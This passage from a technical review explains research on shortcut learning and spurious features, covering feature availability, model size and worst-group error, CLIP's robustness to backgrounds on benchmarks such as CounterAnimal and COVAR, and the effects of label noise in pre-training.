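In the worked example, the spurious feature indicated the right label less often than the core feature but was five times as large. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A feature is more available if it is larger or repeated, and less available if the model has to undo several nonlinear transformations to recover it. The simplicity that Shah and colleagues studied is therefore one kind of availability.

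Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a spurious feature that did so at most as often. Since neither feature was perfect, even a statistically optimal classifier would use both to some extent. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the spurious feature minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the spurious feature was sufficiently more available than the core feature, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were biased towards a feature that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large as the core feature. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units, which makes the model nonlinear, was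 enough to create a bias, and deeper networks were more biased.

The linear result seems to contradict the worked example, where a linear model favours the larger feature. The results probably differ because of the error measure and the length of training. Hermann and colleagues minimised squared error over 100 passes through the data. A linear model that has fully minimised squared error makes the same predictions whatever the scale of its features, because a larger feature gets a smaller weight. The logistic regression in the worked example also eventually stops depending on the spurious feature, but after 100 steps it is still strongly biased towards it.

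They also proved that, in the kernel regime, two-layer linear networks are unbiased but two-layer ReLU networks are biased. A ReLU network leans towards whichever feature has the larger product of availability and a quantity that rises with predictivity. The proof assumes very little noise in the features and replaces the ReLU formula with a simpler approximation. The bias appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so the proof gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size.

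Images gave similar results. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 (a small version of ResNet-50) favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less well. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. Networks may use the background partly because it typically covers much more of a photograph than the animal does.

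Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that a spurious feature's measured availability rose when the feature agreed with the label more often.

### Larger models and memorisation

Making a model larger can raise its error on the group it handles worst, even though a larger model might be expected to have room for both the more available feature and the less available one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) reported this result in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, reweighting the data so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had lower average errors but worst-group errors of more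 than 60%.

They explain this by counting the examples a model has to memorise. In one of their simulations, 300 of the 3,000 training examples broke the spurious correlation. The spurious features were almost free of noise, so a model that used them had to memorise only those 300. The core features were noisy enough to mislead even the best rule about 16% of the time, so a model that used them had to memorise at least about 480. A small model can't memorise either set and has to find a rule that works for all the groups, but a large model can memorise either one, and training favours the spurious features because they leave less to memorise.

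In the simulations, larger models did better on the worst group if the groups were equally large or the core features were informative enough.

Sagawa and colleagues studied a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that it can use to memorise examples. They assumed that the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature is nearly noiseless, and there are at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one. They proved that, with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier then gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Reweighting doesn't help, because it leaves the max-margin boundary unchanged once the model can fit every example. Without noise features, a reweighted model can keep its worst-group error below a quarter.

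These results don't mean that larger models are generally less reliable. Without reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues' models had poor worst-group accuracy at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) examined training without reweighting more closely and found that larger models were generally no less accurate on the worst group. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pre-trained models were more accurate on that group.

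### Feature strength in language models

Most of this theory concerns artificial data or image networks. A 2026 study of language-model classifiers measured which of two features a model learns when both predict the label perfectly. In one case, one class contained only computer code with Spanish text and the other only English prose. The researcher then tested the classifier on code with English text and on Spanish prose, and it sorted them by language.

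The study used 37 text features, including language, formality, capital letters and whether a passage contained lies. These features formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair could be matched in two ways, giving 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with either a linear probe or fine-tuning, which retrains the model's own weights.

A single strength score for each feature was enough to predict most results. As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' scores predicts which will win and by how much. To test this, the researcher estimated the scores without one pair's result and used them to predict it. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third.

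The strongest features included language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters), which mark the whole passage. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If all the lies in a detector's training data also have an emotional tone, for example, the detector will probably learn the tone. In one test, a fine-tuned classifier had learned to use tone instead of truth, so it labelled a passage in which every sentence was false "not emotional".

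For probes, a feature's strength mostly matched how far it shifted the model's average internal representation, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. Fine-tuning was less predictable. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it but barely affected a probe. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning gave more strength to all the safety-related features, especially harmful advice, though the others remained fairly weak.

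A single number doesn't fully explain which feature a model relies on. In fine-tuning, reversing which values of two features were paired sometimes changed which feature the model used, and the rankings from probes and fine-tuning agreed less when six features competed at once. The study also found that the number of counterexamples in the training data mattered, rather than their share. This fits poorly with the worked example, where the share determines the first gradient.

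The researcher doubted the study's rigour because AI systems wrote most of the code and nobody reviewed it in detail. The biggest worry was that language models wrote most of the test passages. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but that the overall story had about an 80% chance of being correct.

### Which explanations compete

Several of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. Availability affects which feature a network learns first, and gradient starvation explains why it then learns the others slowly. Statistical skew is the lasting effect of that slow learning in linear models. Geometric skew and memorisation both concern the solution that training reaches, and in both cases the spurious feature lets a model fit the data with smaller weights.

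The disagreement is over whether longer training would solve the problem. It would if statistical skew were the only cause, though perhaps not in any practical amount of time, but not if the max-margin solution itself uses the spurious feature, as in Puli and colleagues' experiments. Both effects can occur in the same network, and the experiment with copied examples shows that the skew effect can occur without the max-margin effect. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), also reports that traces of spurious features remain after a network has learned the core ones.

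Shah and colleagues' results seem to count against the max-margin explanation, since their networks learned a boundary close to the training examples when a more distant one was available. But Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the max-margin results apply to distances between a network's internal features. A boundary can be far from the examples in terms of those features and still close to them in the original input.

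The explanations also differ on what happens as models grow:

| Explanation | Prediction for larger models |
|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Extra width alone doesn't remove it |
| Gradient starvation | Extra width alone doesn't remove it, since the proof already assumes unlimited width |
| Statistical skew | No direct prediction; the strength of the correlation and the length of training matter |
| Geometric skew | No direct prediction; the relative size of the weights needed for each group matters |
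| Availability | Greater depth increases the bias |
| Memorisation | Worse in the worst group if exceptions are few and the core feature is noisy, otherwise often better |

None of the proofs covers pre-training, which changes how available each feature is before training on the downstream task begins. Hermann and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet helped, but the networks were still sensitive to the background. A larger pre-trained model may therefore do better because its core features are easier to extract, even if greater size would increase the bias of a network trained from scratch.

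## Whether web-scale image and text data made models robust, from 2021

Pre-training affects which features a model can extract easily, so broader pre-training data might prevent shortcuts that later training can't remove. In 2021, CLIP looked like strong evidence for this because it lost much less accuracy than earlier models on sketches, artworks and unusual photographs. Researchers have since disagreed about what caused that advantage and whether it extends to animals on unfamiliar backgrounds.

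### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. At each step, the training program takes a batch of pairs and computes the similarity *s*(i, j) between every image i and every text j, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The error for image i is

−ln [ exp(*s*(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(i, j)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the texts j in the batch. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right text. Suppose a batch has three captions, and a photograph of a polar bear has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. With τ at 0.05, the exponentials are about 403, 55 and 7, so the right caption gets a probability of 87%. A second error term does the same for each text across all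 the images.

The trained model can then classify images without any labelled examples by comparing each image with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a polar bear". This is called zero-shot classification.

The matching task doesn't require the model to recognize the animal. If the other captions in the batch describe kitchens and cars, snow is enough to identify the polar bear caption. But CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it had less opportunity to learn patterns peculiar to that dataset, and the web also contains drawings, toys and statues of bears.

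### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often test ImageNet models on variants of ImageNet. ImageNetV2 has new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch have artworks and drawings, ObjectNet has household objects in unusual positions, and ImageNet-A has photographs that an earlier network got wrong.

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on these variants too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across many network designs, training settings and amounts of data. The correlation also held for the WILDS camera-trap and satellite images, but it was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and a set of tissue slides. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that label noise can even reverse the correlation.

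Miller and colleagues proposed an explanation based on Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. In a simple version, a linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the distance from the centre of a class to the classifier's boundary, measured in standard deviations. If a shift multiplies that distance by the same factor for every classifier, the accuracies before and after the shift fall on a straight line when plotted as distances instead of percentages. With a factor of 0.7, an accuracy of 90% (1.28 standard deviations) falls to 82%, and an accuracy of 80% falls to 72%. If the shift adds more noise in some directions than in others, the factor differs between classifiers and the points scatter.

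The line makes it possible to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy),

where β is the value that a line fitted to baseline models predicts. The baseline models are ones trained without any special measures for robustness.

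Suppose baseline models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 60% on a variant. A new model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 72% on the variant then has an effective robustness of 12 points. It also shrinks the accuracy gap between the two test sets by 75%, from 16 points to 4.

A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily useful, because it can still be less accurate than its baseline on both tests. For example, a change to a baseline model might lower its accuracy from 76% to 66% on ImageNet and from 60% to 55% on the variant. If the line predicts 48% on the variant for a model with 66% on ImageNet, the changed model's effective robustness is 7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also reported relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy from the baseline, which is −5 points here. Few of their 204 models had positive values of both measures, and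 none had large values of both.

Radford, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models. Across seven datasets, CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places OpenAI's CLIP models well above the baseline on the average of five ImageNet variants.

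### The search for the cause

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in its training images, its use of captions and its training objective, so any of these could have made it more robust. To separate these explanations, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues collected the original captions of ImageNet photographs for *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They trained some models on the images with captions, as in CLIP, and others on the same images with class labels. On most of the ImageNet variants, both kinds of model showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the variant, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of CLIP's training images was the main cause of its robustness.

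This is good evidence that captions alone don't make a model robust, but weaker evidence that they contribute nothing at web scale, where captions cover far more than ImageNet's classes. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) revisited the question and concluded that training on captions does help make models robust.

Adding more data sources doesn't necessarily improve robustness. In 2022, Thao Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on several captioned datasets, separately and in mixtures. No single source was best for every shift, and mixtures tended to be less robust than the best source in them. This is compatible with Liu and He's finding that an equal mix of image datasets gave the best average result, because a mixture can do well on average without matching the best source on any one test.

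CLIP's training data may also have included images like those in the tests. Sketches of dogs, for example, are more common on the web than in ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled the test images, until the rest were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the remaining data did worse on some test sets but still did well overall, so close matches explain only part of the advantage. However, the remaining data still included some sketches and paintings, so the tests may have differed less from CLIP's training data than from that of its rivals.

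### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the ImageNet variants were the wrong test, because their makers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal to find CLIP's own weaknesses, in four steps:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife.
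2. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, or in which the animal was largely hidden or too small.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, choosing from 14 types such as snow, grass, water and road.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

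The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model used to select the photographs was trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. It was a ViT-B/32, a mid-sized vision transformer that splits each image into 32-by-32-pixel patches. It recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. Its accuracy fell from 87.76% for vultures in the sky to 41.84% for vultures in trees, and from 56.92% for dung beetles on soil to 17.02% for those in a person's hand.

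Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. The table shows the average drop for two larger or finer-grained networks, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The DataComp-1B and DFN-2B datasets had been filtered to keep better image-text pairs.

| Training data | Drop for ViT-B/16 (points) | Drop for ViT-L/14 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.94 | 17.59 |
| LAION-2B | 20.00 | 15.96 |
| OpenAI's data | 16.52 | 15.10 |
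| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 16.12 | 9.39 |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 14.42 | 10.22 |

Increasing the training data from 400 million pairs to two billion from the same source barely reduced the drop for the ViT-B/16. Filtering the data and enlarging the network each reduced it more. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.00 points for the ViT-B/16 and 10.61 for the largest network.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the easy backgrounds were more common in web data. They searched LAION-5B, a larger version of the collection, for each animal and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their count. For polar bears, 17 usable images showed snow and one showed grass. For arctic foxes, snow was the easy background, but grass was slightly more common.

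They also proved that a simplified, linear version of CLIP learns to rely on backgrounds, assuming that the background agrees with the caption in nearly all training pairs and that its signal is strong enough. If the animal's signal has a strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the background's has a strength of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the theorem gives an error rate of at least about 66% when the two disagree. This bound falls to 50% at a background strength of 1.5, the weakest that the theorem covers. The result matches the earlier finding that networks favour the more available feature.

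In experiments on photographs of nine kinds of object, where the background colour matched the class 80% of the time, further training with CLIP's objective made models no more robust than ordinary classifier training did. Captions that named the background colour made no clear difference. These results agree with those of Fang and colleagues on the role of language, although the two papers are often read as contradicting each other.

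### A test built from one model's failures

The CounterAnimal paper's most surprising claim, that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP, is hard to judge because of how the groups were chosen. Even if a model recognised an animal equally well on every background, its measured accuracy would vary between backgrounds by chance. With a true accuracy of 70% and five backgrounds with 100 photographs each, the best and worst backgrounds would typically differ by about 11 points, more than twice the 5% threshold.

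This kind of chance most inflates the results of the model used for the selection, which include the polar bear figures. That model's average drop was 30.18 points, compared with 22 to 24 points for three other ViT-B/32 models trained on different data. When Wang and colleagues replaced its single sentence per class with the average of 80 differently worded ones, its drop fell to 23.46 points. They inferred that the selection had mainly overfitted to the original wording. The polar bear gap is also smaller in a stronger model, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, which recognised every polar bear on snow and 90.91% on grass.

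Effective robustness gives a fairer comparison than the raw drop, because the drop tends to shrink as accuracy rises. A straight line fitted to the paper's 15 ImageNet models predicts that accuracy on the hard group is about 1.485 times accuracy on the easy group, minus 52.7 points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 85.38% on the easy group, so the line predicts 74.1% on the hard group. It scored 70.28%, an effective robustness of −3.8 points. Apart from the ViT-B/32 models, which share the selecting model's design, all the CLIP models in the main comparison are within about four points of the line, and most are slightly below it. They don't show the large advantage that CLIP has on the ImageNet variants, but they aren't at a large disadvantage either.

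Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 9.4 points smaller for the largest network than for the ViT-B/16, but the same line predicts about 7 of those points from the larger network's higher accuracy on the easy group alone. Wang and colleagues still found, in their own analysis of effective robustness, that larger networks and better data helped more than larger datasets did.

They also addressed the selection problem, explaining that they had biased the test towards CLIP on purpose. To show that the method works for other models, they repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the ranking reversed. The table compares OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with ImageNet models that had about the same accuracy on the easy group.

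| Model that chose the groups | Model tested | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.38% | 70.28% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 84.97% | 74.98% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.67% | 67.55% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ImageNet ResNet-101 | 82.35% | 59.46% |

CLIP and ImageNet models each look worse on the version of the test built from their own kind's failures. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds learn different spurious correlations, which is plausible, but it also means that neither version can show which kind is more robust in general. ImageNet-A has the same problem and favours CLIP, because it consists of photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong.

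*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other models on ImageNet photographs that had not been selected using either kind of model. Existing labels recorded what was unusual about each photograph. At a given overall accuracy, the CLIP models did about as well as the others on unusual backgrounds. They did better on six of the ten factors, including texture, colour and object size, and worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, so here too more data from one source didn't change what kind of errors the models made. However, the ImageNet photographs may include few of the backgrounds on which CLIP does badly.

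### How much of the drop comes from the background

The easy and hard photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by leaves. Two later studies tried to separate the effect of the background from the effects of these other differences.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the background from each photograph by outlining the objects with a segmentation model, cutting out the animal, placing it on plain grey and enlarging it to fill the frame. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the easy and hard groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as an extra input indicating which region to focus on. Its gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2, but the background was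 still in the picture and could still influence the model.

They concluded that the hard photographs are harder by roughly 8 to 10 points for reasons other than the background. One weakness is that they used the correct label to choose the outline, picking the one for which the model gave that label the highest probability. The gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points, when they chose without the label. Cutting out and enlarging the animals also makes their sizes more similar, so the background may not account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared.

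*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) examined which parts of an image led a model to the wrong answer. Its method groups the patches of an image into seven clusters, hides each cluster from the model in turn and measures how much the similarity between the image and the class name falls. An error counts as background-driven if the clusters that matter most for the wrong answer lie mainly outside the object.

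A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method attributed only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones to the background. Across both groups, 60.4% of errors were confusions between classes that look alike, as judged by GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rejected the assumption that the drop in accuracy on hard photographs measures reliance on backgrounds. They also found correct answers that did depend on the background. For example, the model identified a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams, from the water around it.

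Converting their shares into shares of all photographs gives background-driven error rates of about 2.0% for easy photographs and 3.4% for hard ones. By this measure, the background explains 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, or about a tenth, whereas removing the background closed about 43% of the gap in the experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues.

The two figures don't necessarily conflict. A model that relies mainly on the spotted coat may score jaguar and cheetah almost equally, and the background can then change its answer. The clustering method attributes that error to the similarity between the species, even though removing the background would have corrected it. The lower figure therefore probably underestimates the background's effect. By either figure, more than half of the CounterAnimal drop has other causes.

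### Controlled changes in COVAR

Ordinary photographs can't isolate these causes, so Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a benchmark that changes one property at a time. They took 50 ImageNet images from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds, from a beach to a living room. Each of the resulting 33,000 images also has 11 altered versions, which change properties such as the object's size, viewpoint or orientation, for a total of 396,000 images.

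New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.78 points on average. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The method attributed 15.6% of errors to the background, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal, though confusion between similar classes was still more common.

Smaller objects and new viewpoints lowered accuracy further, apparently for different reasons. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B scored 62.2% on images with new backgrounds, 32.6% when the object was also smaller and 30.3% when the viewpoint also changed. The share of its errors driven by backgrounds rose from 15.7% to 30.2% for smaller objects, but only to 17.1% for new viewpoints. Backgrounds matter most when they fill most of the picture, as the experiments with enlarged birds in Waterbirds also suggested. CounterAnimal excludes photographs in which the animal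 is small, so it may miss the cases where CLIP relies on backgrounds most.

The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* lists the models' most common predictions for each background. On railway tracks, they often predicted locomotive, bullet train or freight car, whatever the object was. One African elephant was classified as a freight car once the researchers shrank it. The supplement also reports a study in which 41 people rated how well the edited images preserved the object, with an average of 4.86 out of 5. The drops in accuracy probably overstate what happens with real photographs, because artificial images may still contain flaws that affect the models but that people overlook, and combinations such as a shark in a living room rarely occur in practice.

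COVAR gives less support than CounterAnimal to the idea that larger networks or filtered data reduce reliance on backgrounds. Larger networks made fewer errors overall, but the background caused about the same proportion of them. With new backgrounds, that proportion was 16.9% for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and 17.8% for the largest LAION-2B network. It was only slightly lower, at 15.7%, for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, and the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B had a much higher proportion than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 (23.6% against 14.0%).

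### Multimodal models built on CLIP

Many models that answer questions about images use a CLIP network to process the picture and pass the result to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, on CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers per animal. Their accuracy dropped by 8.26 and 9.97 points, less than that of most CLIP models, but the smaller drops are not a sign of greater robustness. LLaVA was right on only 40.06% of the easy photographs, so it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 86.38% to 72.12% on the same 20-answer test, a loss of about a sixth.

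The language model can help in other cases. Tu and colleagues found that LLaVA did better than CLIP alone on a set of difficult computer-generated images with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials.

Those models are now several generations old. Newer ones, including leading models of 2026, still seem to rely on the surroundings, judging by Vo and colleagues' counting tests and Gurram and colleagues' tests on images with erased lesions. Neither experiment isolates the effect of training on captions, because these models also go through several later stages of training.

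### What a classifier adds to CLIP's features

CLIP uses other unintended cues besides backgrounds. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for them without deciding beforehand what to test. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as the sum of a few components from a large learned set. Many of these components match a recognisable concept. The researchers then estimated how much each component contributed to the model's score for a class, and inspected by hand any component that contributed far more to an image's score than it normally did for that class.

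This turned up more than 220 failures of four kinds. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Others came from compound names such as "Egyptian cat", from writing in the image, or from spurious visual correlations. Larger CLIP models did better but still had these problems. An ordinary classifier doesn't have the first two kinds of failure, because it learns its classes from labelled examples and not from their names.

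Linear classifiers trained on CLIP features handled ambiguous names and writing in images better than zero-shot classification with the same features, but they relied more on spurious correlations. A zero-shot classifier can't learn the accidental patterns of a downstream dataset because it isn't trained on one.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from the features of a CLIP model specialised for skin images. A red tint made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When they added red to the test images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a new classifier after adding random amounts of the red signal to the features, so that red no longer predicted the label. Adding red to the images lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas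 by only 5.1 points.

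## What label errors in pre-training do to later tasks, from 2023

People who build on a pre-trained model usually can't check or correct the labels it learned from. In 2018, Mahajan and colleagues found that randomly replacing 10% of the hashtags on a billion images lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but they measured only in-distribution accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) also added noise on purpose, but tested the resulting models both in distribution and under distribution shift.

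### Corrupted labels and captions

Chen and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on two datasets. In ImageNet, they changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels to another class at random. For YFCC15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, they trained networks in the same way as CLIP and corrupted the same percentages of the data by swapping captions between random pairs. They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its features.

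The in-distribution tests used 14 datasets, including flowers, aircraft, house numbers, satellite images and tissue samples. They trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. "In-distribution" therefore refers only to the downstream task, since tissue samples look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. The out-of-distribution tests used DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object as photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. They trained a probe on photographs or sketches and tested it on the other three styles. They also tested the caption-trained networks on six variants of ImageNet.

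Networks pre-trained with 5% or 10% noise did better on the in-distribution tasks than networks pre-trained without added noise, but larger amounts of noise lowered accuracy. On the out-of-distribution tasks, any added noise lowered accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. Within DomainNet, the network with 5% noise did better on new images in the style its probe had trained on, but worse on images in the other styles.

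Noise did not improve the networks' accuracy on ImageNet itself. The table shows the accuracy of the networks trained on ImageNet and the zero-shot accuracy of those trained on captions.

| Pre-training data | No added noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.96% | 79.18% | 78.61% | 76.27% | 73.11% |
| YFCC15M | 32.64% | 30.86% | 29.54% | 27.72% | 26.53% |

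The in-distribution benefit also seems too small to justify leaving errors in a dataset. When Chen and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small two-layer network, average accuracy for the ImageNet models was 73.96% without added noise and 73.97% with 5%. For the YFCC15M models, the figures were 66.11% and 66.19%. YFCC15M wasn't perfectly clean even without added noise, because its Flickr captions often describe their pictures poorly.

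In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments with a vision transformer and up to 27 million image-text pairs, and found the same pattern. The transformer lost more accuracy to noise on ImageNet itself, falling from 78.70% to 68.12% at 30% noise.

They also tried two ways of adapting the network itself instead of only training a classifier on top. LoRA, which trains small modules added inside a frozen network, reduced the differences between the noisy and clean models. Retraining all the weights reduced them further, leaving little difference for ResNet-50 but a clear gap for the transformer. A downstream user can therefore undo some of the damage by retraining the whole model, but this isn't possible for someone who only receives its features.

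Another experiment restricted the noise to ImageNet classes that also occur in CIFAR-100. Accuracy began to fall at a lower noise rate on tasks involving those classes than on unrelated tasks. This tests errors concentrated in some classes, but not systematic confusions like the one between tortoises and tortoise-shell glasses in JFT-300M. The largest dataset was also about a hundredth the size of the web collections used for large CLIP models.

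### Two measures of the feature space

To find out why noise had these effects, Chen and colleagues examined the networks' features. They put the feature vectors of all the images in a downstream dataset into a matrix, with one row per image, and computed its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the features extend in one direction. If σ₁ is the largest of them and *p*ᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values, the two measures are

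- singular value entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,
- largest singular value ratio = −ln *p*₁.

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of singular values, but three are enough to show how the measures behave.

| Shares of the three singular values | Entropy | Negative log of the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.92 |

The entropy is higher when the features extend more evenly in all directions, up to a maximum of ln 3 (about 1.10) for three values. By its formula, the second measure rises when the dominant direction's share shrinks, which happened as the researchers added noise. The paper's text correctly says that this measure rises with noise, but a figure caption says that it falls.

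They suggest that a network needs extra directions to fit wrong labels. With a little noise, some of these directions also help separate the classes in a new task, but with more noise, too many of them encode errors. They link the out-of-distribution losses to a smaller dominant direction, which earlier work had associated with features that transfer well.

This explanation is plausible, but the two measures give it little independent support. As the table shows, a more even spread raises both, so they largely measure the same change. The entropy also kept rising at noise levels where in-distribution accuracy had started to fall. It can't show whether a direction separates new classes or encodes errors.

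### NMTune

Chen and colleagues used this analysis to design a correction called NMTune, which works without access to the pre-trained model's weights. It passes the frozen features **F** through a small two-layer network to get new features **Z**, then trains a classifier on **Z**. The training error is

L = L(classification) + 0.01 × [L(consistency) + L(covariance) + L(dominant)].

The consistency term keeps **Z** close to **F**, so the new network retains what the model learned in pre-training. The covariance term penalises correlations between different features, which encourages them to carry different information and raises the entropy. The last term, −σ₁/Σσᵢ, rewards a large dominant direction. It partly opposes the covariance term, which favours an even spread rather than a concentrated one.

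Chen and colleagues tested NMTune on models that other groups had pre-trained on large datasets. The table shows average out-of-distribution accuracy on DomainNet. The middle column shows results for the same two-layer network as NMTune, without the three extra terms.

| Model and pre-training data | Linear probe | Two-layer network | NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, JFT-300M | 44.13% | 45.95% | 46.84% |
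| Swin-L, ImageNet-21K | 50.88% | 51.21% | 52.35% |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B | 66.89% | 69.50% | 70.47% |

NMTune gave the best average in every case, but for two of the three models the two-layer network alone accounted for most of the gain. NMTune also improved language models, including an OpenAI model that the researchers could access only through its API. But on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, NMTune did worse than a linear probe for almost every image model.

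It is less clear whether NMTune repairs damage from noise. On the in-distribution tasks, its accuracy gain over the plain two-layer network was 1.10 points for the ImageNet network without added noise, 0.90 points at 5% noise and 1.14 points at 10%. The gains for the YFCC15M networks at the same noise levels were 1.23, 1.25 and 1.02 points. A method that specifically removed the effects of noise should help the noisy networks more. Nobody has a correctly labelled copy of JFT-300M or LAION-2B to pre-train on, so the results on large models can't settle the question.

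### Catastrophic inheritance

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, treat label noise as part of a wider problem they call "catastrophic inheritance", the harm that faults in pre-training data cause in downstream tasks. These faults include duplicated or mismatched examples, test questions that leaked into the training data, rare concepts with too few examples, and harmful content.

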